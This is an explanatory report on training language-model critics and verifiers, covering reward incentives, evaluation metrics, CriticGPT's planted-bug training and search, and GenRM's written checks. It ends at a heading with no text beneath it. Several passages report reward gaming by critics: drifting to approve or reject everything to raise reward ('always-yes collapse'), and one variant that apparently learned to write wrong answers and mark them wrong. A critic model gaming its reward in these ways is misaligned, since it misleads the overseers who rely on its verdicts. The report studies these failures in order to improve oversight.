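# Training critic models to find errors rather than endorse answers

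## Critics, and why they tend to approve

A critic is a language model that reads a question and an answer and reports what is wrong with the answer, usually in words. The answer normally comes from another model, the generator. Human reviewers miss many of the mistakes in long programs and hard proofs, and a written critique shows them where to look. Developers can also use a critic's judgements in training, to distinguish the generator's good answers from its bad ones.

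A verifier has a narrower job than a critic, because it gives a verdict or a score on whether the answer is correct and need not say why. The distinction is blurry. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three output formats for models that check mathematics: a single yes or no, a verdict on every step, and a verdict on every step preceded by a written reason. A model that uses the third format is effectively a critic. A reader can check a written complaint about line 12 by looking at that line, whereas a score of 0.3 doesn't identify anything to check.

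### How a critic learns

Most of the designs in the coming sections use reinforcement learning. The model writes many outputs, a reward function scores each one, and training shifts the model towards the high-scoring outputs. This strengthens any habit that raises the reward, including unintended ones.

No program can compute a score for open-ended work, so people compare outputs and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and scores new outputs in their place. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates outcome reward models, which score a whole response, from process reward models, which score each reasoning step. A process reward model can show where a solution went wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, as evidence that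 step-level supervision can improve mathematical reasoning. However, step scores are harder to collect, and badly specified ones are easier to game.

### Two escapes from the reward

Suppose a critic must label each answer correct or flawed, and earns a point for every right label. If 70% of the training answers are correct, a critic that always approves is right 70% of the time without reading them. A critic that actually evaluates the answers has to beat that figure, and early in training it may not. Rewarding only caught flaws creates the opposite problem, because a critic that always objects catches every flaw and scores perfectly. Every design in the following sections tries to prevent both strategies.

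Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, worked out how strongly the mix of answers tilts a critic. Let p be the share of correct answers in training, a the chance that the critic approves a correct answer, and c the chance that it rejects a wrong one. With equal pay for both kinds of right verdict, the expected reward is proportional to

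p·a + (1 − p)·c

If a critic's skill barely changes over a short stretch of training, the share of correct answers it approves (a) and the share of flawed answers it catches (c) have a fixed sum. Raising a by one percentage point then lowers c by one point and changes the reward by 2p − 1 points, where p is the share of answers that are correct. At p = 0.7, the critic gains 0.4 points of reward for every point of flaw detection it loses. Below p = 0.5, the same reward favors objecting. The fixed sum is an approximation, since an improving critic raises both numbers, but it separates the incentive to approve or object from changes in skill.

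In Yang and colleagues' own runs, training pushed the critic towards objecting, because most of the generator's answers were wrong. The generator, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, got about 10% of the training problems right early on and about 45% late. They therefore added a filter that kept one correct and one wrong answer per question. On a balanced test, where guessing yields 50%, the critic judged 78.6% of answers correctly with the filter and 74.9% without it.

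Even with balanced data, the designer must choose how much to reward each kind of correct verdict. Yang and colleagues tried a reward of 0.8 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0.6 for approving a correct one. To maximise its reward, a critic should then object whenever it thinks the chance of an error is above 43%, rather than the 50% that equal rewards would imply. The trained critic did object more readily, and swapping the two rewards made it approve more readily, so a critic's leaning depends to a fair degree on the rewards the designer chooses. In another variant, the model trained only on critiquing, but it also wrote the answers it critiqued and kept producing new ones during training. It seems to have learned to write wrong answers and mark all of them wrong, so always objecting was rewarded even though the reward was symmetric.

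Other groups have seen critics drift towards rejecting everything or approving everything. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on data in which about 75% of the answers were wrong, and it soon drifted towards calling every answer false. Sampling equal numbers of correct and wrong answers fixed this. *CoVerRL* (2026) describes a small Llama model that ended up rejecting nearly every solution, whether correct or wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports the opposite failure in a single model that both writes responses and checks them. The model could raise its reward by approving more responses as well as by writing better ones, and it came to approve almost everything, which the paper calls "always-yes collapse". Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell by roughly 19 points in 400 training steps.

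A critic that avoids both escapes can still earn reward it does not deserve. Random guessing gets half the verdicts right on a balanced set, and each correct guess earns full reward, however bad the reasons given for it. The *Critique to Verify* experiments give a rough idea of how often critics reach the right verdict for bad reasons. The team kept only synthetic critiques whose final verdict was correct, then had people read samples of 30. The readers judged the content accurate in 77% to 80% of cases, so about a fifth of the critiques argued badly for a correct verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) designed its test data to measure verdicts and reasons separately. It grades a model once on whether it calls a solution correct or flawed, and again on whether the error it names matches the one a human expert found.

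### Measuring a critic

Three numbers describe most of a critic's performance. *Flaw recall* is the share of flawed answers that the critic catches. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that it marks as flawed. *Precision* is the share of its reported flaws that are real.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and each rejected answer counts as one reported flaw. Critic A, which is cautious, catches 40% of the flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of the correct answers. Critic B catches 90% and raises false alarms on 25%. The table gives results for both critics and for one that always approves, first on these answers and then on those of a better generator that produces only 50 flawed answers in 1,000.

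| Flawed answers | Critic | Flaws caught | False alarms | Precision | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | A | 120 | 35 | 77% | 79% |
| 300 of 1,000 | B | 270 | 175 | 61% | 80% |
| 300 of 1,000 | Always approves | 0 | 0 | none | 70% |
| 50 of 1,000 | A | 20 | about 48 | 30% | 92% |
| 50 of 1,000 | B | 45 | about 238 | 16% | 76% |
| 50 of 1,000 | Always approves | 0 | 0 | none | 95% |

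The upper and lower halves of the table show the same critics judging different answers. Precision fell from 77% in the upper half to about 30% in the lower half for A, and from 61% to about 16% for B. At 16%, a reader of B's reports would see about five false complaints for every real one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed flaw does. The accuracy figures in the last column are more misleading, because the critic that never objects has the highest accuracy of the three when flaws are rare.

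Real test sets show the same effect. For *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had investment bankers judge AI agents' work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, against 2,464 criteria. The work met 66.3% of them, so a verifier that always answers "met" would be 66.3% accurate but detect none of the unmet criteria. The paper therefore reports F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the unmet criteria rather than accuracy. The always-"met" verifier has an F1 of zero.

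Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Dücker and colleagues treat failures as the positive class, so a false positive is a correct item that the verifier rejects. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) defines it as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise applies the term to a critic that endorses a wrong answer. The meanings of precision and recall also depend on which class is positive. Recchia and colleagues compute F1 with correct solutions as the positive class, so a model can have high recall by approving good work while still missing flaws. From here on, this report calls a correct answer marked as flawed a *false alarm* and a wrong answer that is approved a *missed flaw*, whatever terms the original paper used.

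### The lean towards approval

Models without special training as critics mostly err by approving flawed work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to check feedback that the same models had written on 366 buggy student programs. Human experts had already labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments, a false alarm rate below 4%, but they typically rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked excellent because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments, 53.5%, but also had the highest false alarm rate, 16.2%.

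Adding judges helped less than one might hope. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, and Jain and colleagues raised this to 30.9% by letting any four objections overrule the rest. The judges probably missed many of the same flaws, because a veto that easy to trigger should have caught far more if their misses had been independent.

One reason may be that a checker tends to share the blind spots of the model it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that the more a verifier's own solutions resemble the solver's, the more often it accepts the solver's wrong answers. This is a problem for using a model to check its own work. Another reason is that critics sometimes check an answer against its own framing, and a wrong answer can be consistent with that framing. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed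 a wrong answer had adopted its framing, such as its proposed rule for a puzzle, and checked the work against that instead of the problem statement.

Critics commonly lean toward approval, but not all do. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that model-based verifiers tend to accept too much, and reports an exception. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) still finds "pronounced over-acceptance" when newer, stronger models judge advanced proofs, a case that a later section discusses.

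### The first trained critics

The line of work that led to today's critics began at OpenAI with *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique objected that the story was set in a video game. The models learned by imitating critiques that people had written, without a reward that they could learn to game.

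To see whether the critiques helped, the team gave people a long passage and a summary and asked them to list every flaw they could find. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws. On summaries the model had written, people working alone found something to criticise in 54% of cases, compared with 78% for people who saw the critiques.

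Readers who get help from a model may make more criticisms without making better ones, since a tired reader may click on whatever the model suggests. Saunders and colleagues checked for this with some deliberately misleading summaries, whose writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Readers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers, who knew the summaries best, also judged every other criticism of them. They accepted 73% of those from unassisted readers and 71% of those from assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were nearly as sound as the rest. But they rejected more than a quarter of the criticisms from each group.

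Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model that can tell an answer is bad can describe what is wrong with it. The models had learned a separate yes-or-no task, judging whether an answer contained any flaw. The researchers compared the two abilities by using each to choose between two answers to the same question. In one condition, they chose the answer using the model's yes-or-no score. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the researchers chose the answer with the milder flaw. They measured the gap between recognising and describing flaws as the difference in quality between the answers chosen in the two conditions.

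On summaries, models were better at recognizing a flawed answer than at stating what was wrong with it, and larger models did not narrow the gap. The same held for 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about making a formula true, but the gap ran the other way on six-digit addition and on RACE, a reading comprehension test. The team interpreted the summary result to mean that models may have relevant knowledge that they do not put into critiques. That would be worrying, because a reviewer can't use a flaw that a model detects but never mentions. The evidence for this interpretation is weaker than it first looks, because, as the team points out, the yes-or-no score could rest on cues such as a particular writer's style, which predict a bad summary without identifying any flaw in it. The critiques also had outside help from a person (or, for the puzzles, a program) who threw out the invalid ones, which probably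 explains the reversed gaps on the simpler tasks.

The critique task forced the model to name a flaw even when the summary was perfect, and only the separate yes-or-no score could show that the model had found none. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. This problem became more serious once researchers began training critics on a reward, as they did with CriticGPT, the direct successor to this work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT mostly on code into which people had inserted bugs.

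## CriticGPT, trained on bugs that people inserted

Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries to test whether critiques helped readers. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws to train a critic. They took answers that ChatGPT had written to real coding requests, paid contractors to hide bugs in them, and trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point the bugs out. OpenAI planned to use such critics to help its human raters, but CriticGPT was a research system. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes OpenAI's later code reviewer, says that CriticGPT shaped the reviewer's methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

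CriticGPT writes its critique as comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and objects that a directory with a similar name would pass the check. The objection is correct, because the path /safedir_old/passwords.txt starts with "/safedir" but is outside the directory.

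The full critique printed by McAleese and colleagues also listed as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, though the user had asked for nothing more. It included a warning about "unintended vulnerabilities" as well. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues. A single critique can thus describe a serious bug and also include padding, and someone has to decide how much reward it deserves.

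### Planting the bugs

Each contractor received an answer that was mostly Python and inserted one or more subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. They then ran an existing critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for them and the critics to find. The researchers updated the contractors' critic twice during data collection, so contractors designed much of the data to get past ChatGPT and much of it to get past an early CriticGPT.

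The rule probably also made the data more informative. If a critic catches a bug every time, ranking its critiques provides little training signal, because they don't differ on the most important point, whether they caught the bug.

Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions:

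- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any other clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain a nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint, or a fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the others?

The team trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model.

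This design discourages a critic from approving everything, because most of the training code contained a bug and a critique that missed it tended to rank low. It protects less well against invented flaws. Contractors had instructions to favour accurate critiques without nitpicks, so a fake problem should have lowered a critique's rank, but only if the contractor recognised it as fake. Knowing about the planted bug helped contractors judge whether a critique caught that bug, but not whether its other complaints were true. The ratings reflect this difference, as two contractors rating the same critique agreed much more often on whether it included the known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks.

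### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to rank

A planted bug makes critiques easier to rank, because the contractor knows of one serious flaw for certain and can quickly see which critiques mention it. Suppose instead that a forty-line program has no planted bug, and one critique says that a library call fails on empty input while another says that a loop skips the last item. The contractor has to work out whether either claim is true and whether both critiques missed something worse. A contractor who can't tell may choose by style. The program may also have no serious flaw for even an excellent critic to find.

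McAleese and colleagues found that two contractors comparing the same pair of critiques often disagreed about which was better when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated code. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and they could read its description. The reward model learns from these rankings, so disagreement among contractors adds noise to the critic's reward.

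The team also trained critics without inserted bugs, using only comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both natural and inserted bugs. The researchers suspect that the noisier rankings produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but training without inserted bugs also left fewer answers with a severe flaw to find, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The grading was also less reliable than in the main experiments because GPT-4 did it instead of human raters.

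### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning made the critic cautious. It raised fewer complaints and more of them were real, but on natural bugs its critiques could be less complete than those of ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. The researchers had also noticed that longer critiques were more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include an invented one. They wanted to adjust this balance without retraining the model, so they added a search that runs each time the critic is used. They called it Force Sampling Beam Search. An ordinary beam search extends several partial outputs at once and keeps only the most promising. This version also forces the critic to keep quoting code:

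1. The program starts the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so the critic has to pick a passage of the answer and comment on it. The critic writes four continuations.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program reopens both by removing the marker that ends the text, along with the last paragraph if it quotes no code. It adds a new quotation marker, and the critic writes four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
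4. The program again keeps the best two and extends them, until it has completed four rounds. The rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
5. From all 28, including the short ones from early rounds, the program picks the critique with the highest final score.

The final score is

reward + length modifier × number of highlights

where a highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. The length modifier is the amount of reward that the search will give up for one more highlight. Suppose three of the candidates have the following invented rewards. Critique A makes two solid points, B makes four points of which one is doubtful, and C makes six, several of them weak.

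| Critique | Highlights | Reward | Score at modifier 0 | Score at modifier 0.3 | Score at modifier 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 1.1 | 1.1 | **2.3** | 3.1 |
| C | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | **3.3** |

With no bonus for length, A wins. B wins at any modifier between 0.2 and 0.4, and C wins above that. The rewards don't change across the three cases, so the operator can choose a thorough critic or a careful one by changing only the modifier.

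McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave critiques with an average of two, three, four and five highlights. Most of their results for "CriticGPT" use the four-highlight setting. They also ran the search on ChatGPT's critiques, which became more complete but never very precise, so the search could not replace the training. They could not say which setting was best, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of human ratings for each setting and train a separate model on each set.

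The search can't conclude that code has no bugs, because the forced quotation makes every candidate start by quoting some code to object to, even if the code is perfect. This matters little on test sets where every answer has a known bug, but it would matter a great deal in everyday use, where many answers have none.

### Inserted bugs and bugs that people had caught

The team tested the critic on two kinds of bug. The first were inserted bugs that they had kept out of training. The second, which they called human-detected bugs, were ChatGPT's own mistakes, taken from cases where a rater had given the code a low score and described a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average.

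CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each answer and could run the code. But they wrote fewer comments than the models, and some did not know the libraries involved.

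The researchers also trained critics of several sizes and compared them with ChatGPT models of the same sizes. By extending the trend for ChatGPT, they estimated that it would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to miss as few inserted bugs as the trained critic. (Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text.) They call this extrapolation naive. Part of the advantage may also come from familiarity with the kinds of bugs people think of inserting, because CriticGPT had trained on bugs from the same contractors and ChatGPT had not. The team's own comparison suggests this, since CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The team also observed that CriticGPT "learns to omit many types of error that were rarer" among the inserted bugs.

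The best-known result on natural bugs is that raters preferred model-written critiques in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's two accounts give different comparisons. The paper's abstract compares them with *human* critiques, while OpenAI's post compares CriticGPT's critiques with *ChatGPT's*. Both are correct, because the rates were nearly identical, at 62.8% against people and 62.7% against ChatGPT. These rates measure preference, not the share of bugs caught. OpenAI partly credits the win over ChatGPT to fewer nitpicks and invented problems, so a critic could score higher without finding more bugs.

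The comparison with ChatGPT was also uneven, since the production version had received much more training than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this version on natural bugs. This is the best evidence in the paper that training on inserted bugs helps a model find natural ones.

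Neither test set contained natural bugs that people had missed, which are the ones reviewers most need a critic to find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) gives an idea of how much this can inflate a critic's score. It benchmarked AI code reviewers on changes to real software projects. The best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change, but only 64.2% of those that people found afterwards.

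Another of McAleese and colleagues' experiments used problems from programming contests, where automatic tests show whether a solution works. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had twenty minutes to choose the working one and could not run the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because the generator had needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critic, an early version without the search, wrote only one critique per solution. Even so, this was the team's most direct test of whether critiques lead people to the correct judgement.

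The project also complicated a finding by Saunders and colleagues that, on summaries, models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at saying what was wrong with it. McAleese's team trained classifiers to recognise altered code and looked at the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of those cases. A classifier's score is therefore a poor measure of what a model could say about an answer, and the researchers left the question of hidden knowledge open.

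### People working with the critic

CriticGPT's critiques contained far more nitpicks and invented bugs than human critiques did, though fewer than ChatGPT's. To see whether people could filter these out, the team gave contractors CriticGPT's comments as a first draft of their own review. Contractors commonly kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added new ones.

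The resulting reviews were much more complete than those of contractors working alone. They were about as complete as the critic's own reviews but had fewer spurious flaws. Changing the length modifier could not achieve this, because any setting that removed as many spurious flaws also made the critique less complete.

It is debatable whether this counts as a success for teamwork. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, says that CriticGPT outperformed individual people but could not help the human-AI team exceed the AI's own performance. The overall preferences support this claim, since raters preferred assisted reviews to unassisted ones in 60.4% of cases, no better than the 62.8% that CriticGPT achieved without a person. But the people did remove false complaints, which is valuable if the reviews decide which answers a model learns from, because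 a false complaint would then penalise good work.

### Answers that a rater had called "flawless"

The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT's general training data, most of which was not code. They had it review answers that one rater had called "flawless", this time without the search, so that it could also report no problem. When it did report one, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

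The critiques may not have made reviewers four times as likely to notice an error, because the 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. Suppose a second reviewer without critiques would mark down 60 of 1,000 such answers. If the critic flags 250 answers, including all 60, reviewers would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without reading the critiques. In that case, the critic helped only by choosing which answers to review again. If it had instead flagged answers at random, reviewers without critiques would have marked down about 6% of the flagged answers, and the other 18 percentage points would come from reading the critiques. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed a second group to review the same flagged answers without the critiques.

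Even if the critiques did change the ratings, some of the changes may have been mistakes. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing a problem that the model invented. Later experiments with other kinds of AI assistance suggest that people have trouble resisting a model's errors:

- Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people's judgements with and without help on tasks such as spotting deception. On the questions that an AI model got wrong when it worked alone, panels of three people were right 36.7% of the time unaided. When a version of the model offered three possible answers with reasons, the panels were right only 20.6% of the time. The comparison was observational, so the help may not account for the whole drop.
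- Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two likeliest answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, with no significant gain where it was wrong.
- In the DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on a fact-checking assistant that displayed its reasoning, verdict and confidence. They relied on it more sensibly when it showed only search results and quoted evidence.

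A critique argues that something is wrong, but it also quotes the passage as evidence the reader can check. A line of code is easier to check than a claim about history or medicine, so reviewers may have been easier to mislead on the general answers than on the code.

The result is encouraging for the narrower purpose of finding bad labels in training data. Reviewers find a substantial problem in about one in four (24%) of the flagged answers they check, compared with one in seventeen "flawless" answers picked at random. The yield improved further, with fewer invented problems, when the team started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest. Reviewers also spent time on the other three-quarters of the flags, which were false or too minor to change the rating much. The test also shows that a critic trained on Python bugs can find errors in other kinds of text, but not that this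 training gave it the ability, because the team did not report how an ordinary ChatGPT critic would have done on the same answers.

### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted bugs and a model's natural errors among the key limitations of their work. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) shows how large the effect can be in other systems. Older detectors trained on automatically inserted bugs could exceed 90% accuracy in tests, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct. Some of that drop is probably because bugs are rare in real code, which lowers any detector's precision. But the difference between inserted and real bugs also mattered, and a second round of training on real bugs made the detectors much more useful.

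*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) kept the programs the same and varied only the bugs. Twelve language models reviewed two versions of each of 42 hardware designs. One version contained a mistake that a language model had made when writing the code, and the other contained a single altered operator. The reviewers missed the model's mistake in 28 of 504 reviews and the altered operator in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that an altered operator is one visibly odd symbol, whereas a model's own bug is surrounded by code that the model generated to look right.

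Training a model on realistic inserted errors may not teach it to catch natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to notice mistakes in their own working. For multiplication, they built a program that inserted errors and confirmed that it could reproduce 99% of the mistakes that a small Gemma model naturally made. After training, the model recognised 83% of the inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Wu and colleagues explain that a model makes natural errors in contexts where it is prone to go wrong, and a program that inserts the same errors at random doesn't reproduce those contexts. Their models were checking their own work and had learned by imitation rather than from a reward, so a separate critic might do better.

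CriticGPT's bugs were better than these in that people wrote them to fit the code and tested them against a critic. They turned out to be harder to find than the natural bugs in the test set, but they were still mistakes that a person would think of. The researchers proposed training models to insert the bugs instead, which might produce errors closer to a model's own. Self-Play Critic later did something similar with an opponent that inserts wrong steps into solutions.

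The code was also short. Answers in the training data averaged 300 to 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the critic never had to look through several files. The team did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program, which a critic can't expose by quoting one passage.

Finally, the researchers never trained a model on ratings from people who had used CriticGPT, so they could not say whether better reviews lead to better code. They assumed so, but gave a reason for doubt. Many of the scattered mistakes that reviewers make cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a critic can repeat the same kind of mistake. For example, if it objected whenever a program lacked elaborate error handling, and reviewers accepted this, the next ChatGPT would learn to add it everywhere.

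## Generative verifiers, which reason before the verdict

Training CriticGPT required people to hide bugs and rank critiques. Errors are easier to collect in school mathematics, because a program can compare a model's final answers with an answer key and label thousands of solutions right or wrong. These errors are also natural, since they occur in real attempts to answer correctly. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used such solutions to train GenRM, a verifier that writes out a check before it gives a verdict.

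### From a number to a written check

The older kind of verifier is a classifier. It reads a problem and a solution and outputs r, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the solution is correct. Training minimises a penalty:

- −log r if the solution is correct
- −log(1 − r) if it is wrong

The classifier's loss is 6.9 if it gives a wrong solution a score of 0.999, but only about 0.1 if it gives that solution a score of 0.1. Developers usually build the classifier from a language model, but it outputs the score without first reasoning in text.

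Zhang and colleagues trained the verifier to predict a word instead of a number. The simplest version of GenRM reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and learns to predict the right reply as it would the next word of any text. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes". This version chose between solutions about as well as the classifier or slightly better. Most of the improvement came from a second version, GenRM-CoT (for "chain of thought"), which writes a step-by-step check before answering the question. The check can influence the verdict because the model predicts each word from all the words before it.

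The training data held equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so the verifier gained nothing by leaning towards one verdict. The same model also practised solving problems. Its total loss was

loss on checks + λ × loss on correct solutions

where λ sets how much the solving practice counts. The team used λ = 1/4 for GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Solving practice made the verifier better on every task they tried, although too much of it made the verifier worse.

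### Where the training checks came from

A program could write flawless checks for two simple word puzzles: giving the last letter of each word in a list, and putting the words in alphabetical order. For GSM8K, the team used Gemini 1.0 Pro, the Google model that had written the solutions, to write the checks too.

Filtering the checks by verdict alone would have kept many lucky guesses, so the team also gave Gemini a second solution that reached the correct answer, labelled "Expected Answer", and told it to use this solution to find any wrong step. They then discarded the checks with wrong verdicts and trained the verifier on the rest, without showing it the second solution. This verifier did much better than one trained on checks written without the second solution.

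The team also filtered out solutions that might be mislabeled, since a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. They kept a solution only if more than half of its checks agreed with the answer key. This probably removed some of the subtlest errors too, because the filter can't distinguish a flaw that most checks miss from a bad label. CriticGPT's contractors, by contrast, looked for bugs that the critic sometimes missed.

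### A plausible slip

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 *each* but are 20% off as a bundle. The solution treats $10 as the price of both bundled services together, so it prices the bundle at 80% of $10, or $8, and concludes that Tim saves $60 − $18 = $42. The classifier gave this incorrect solution a score of 0.999.

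GenRM accepts the first two steps but rejects the third. It calculates that the two services cost $20 together and $16 after the discount, so Tim spends $26 and saves $34, and it gives the verdict "No".

A single check can go wrong, so the verifier writes several, with some randomness, and averages the probability of "Yes". Suppose four checks gave 0.01, 0.02, 0.96 and 0.01, with the third one high because it also overlooked "each". The average would be 0.25, still a clear rejection. GenRM normally used 32 checks, and its actual average for Tim's problem was 0.0015. The 32 probabilities therefore add up to 0.048, and since none of them can be higher than that total, every check rejected the solution.

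The checks were less unanimous on harder problems. For one wrong solution to a competition problem about the equation of a line, the average was 0.438, so a large minority of the checks probably approved it. Such disagreement is a useful but weak sign that a verdict is wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025) sampled ten written checks of each step and measured how much the verdicts varied. When a wrong verdict was compared with a right one, the wrong one showed more variation about 68% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.68), where chance would give 50%. Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the checks share.

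### Picking the best of several solutions

Zhang and colleagues mainly measured *best-of-N accuracy*. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, and the one the verifier scores highest counts as the answer. On the word puzzles, GenRM raised accuracy from 5% to 45.3%. It was trained on lists of two to four words and tested on lists of five or six. A perfect verifier choosing from the same solutions would have done only slightly better, so most of the remaining failures came from the generator. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 73% to 93.4%.

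The lower figure in each pair is the accuracy of a single solution with no verifier, so these gains don't show how much the written checks added. The transfer tests allow a fairer comparison. In these tests, verifiers trained only on grade-school problems chose among solutions to harder ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GenRM raised accuracy from 28% to 44.6% and matched the classifier's best result with 6.4 times fewer candidates. The table shows mathematics tests from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

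| Test | No verifier | Classifier | GenRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the gain came from using a verifier of any kind. GenRM's lead over the classifier grew with difficulty, but the last two tests have only about 100 questions each, so the lead there is three or four questions.

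Best-of-N accuracy measures how well a verifier ranks solutions, not how well it catches flaws. Suppose a verifier gives one correct solution 0.98 and fifteen wrong ones 0.90 each. It picks the correct solution and so scores as fully accurate on that problem, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it would approve all fifteen wrong ones, a flaw recall of zero. Problems with no correct candidate don't affect the comparison between verifiers, even though those are where a critic most needs to object. The team also reported the accuracy of individual verdicts, but that figure combines missed flaws and false alarms.

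### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test. It contains 3,400 solutions that twelve models wrote to math problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or declared every step correct, and a verifier has to do the same. Later work on critics, including Self-Play Critic, reports ProcessBench scores.

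The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, rather than of precision and recall. A verifier that identifies the faulty step in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 72, while one that approves everything scores zero. Accuracy on correct solutions is 100% minus the false alarm rate. Accuracy on flawed solutions is stricter than flaw recall because it counts a detected flaw only if the verifier also locates it.

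The experts also found wrong steps in solutions that had the right final answer, in 3.5% of them on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. An answer key was therefore a fairly safe source of labels for GenRM's grade-school problems, but using one on olympiad problems would mean labeling many flawed solutions as correct.

### Verifiers that judge every step

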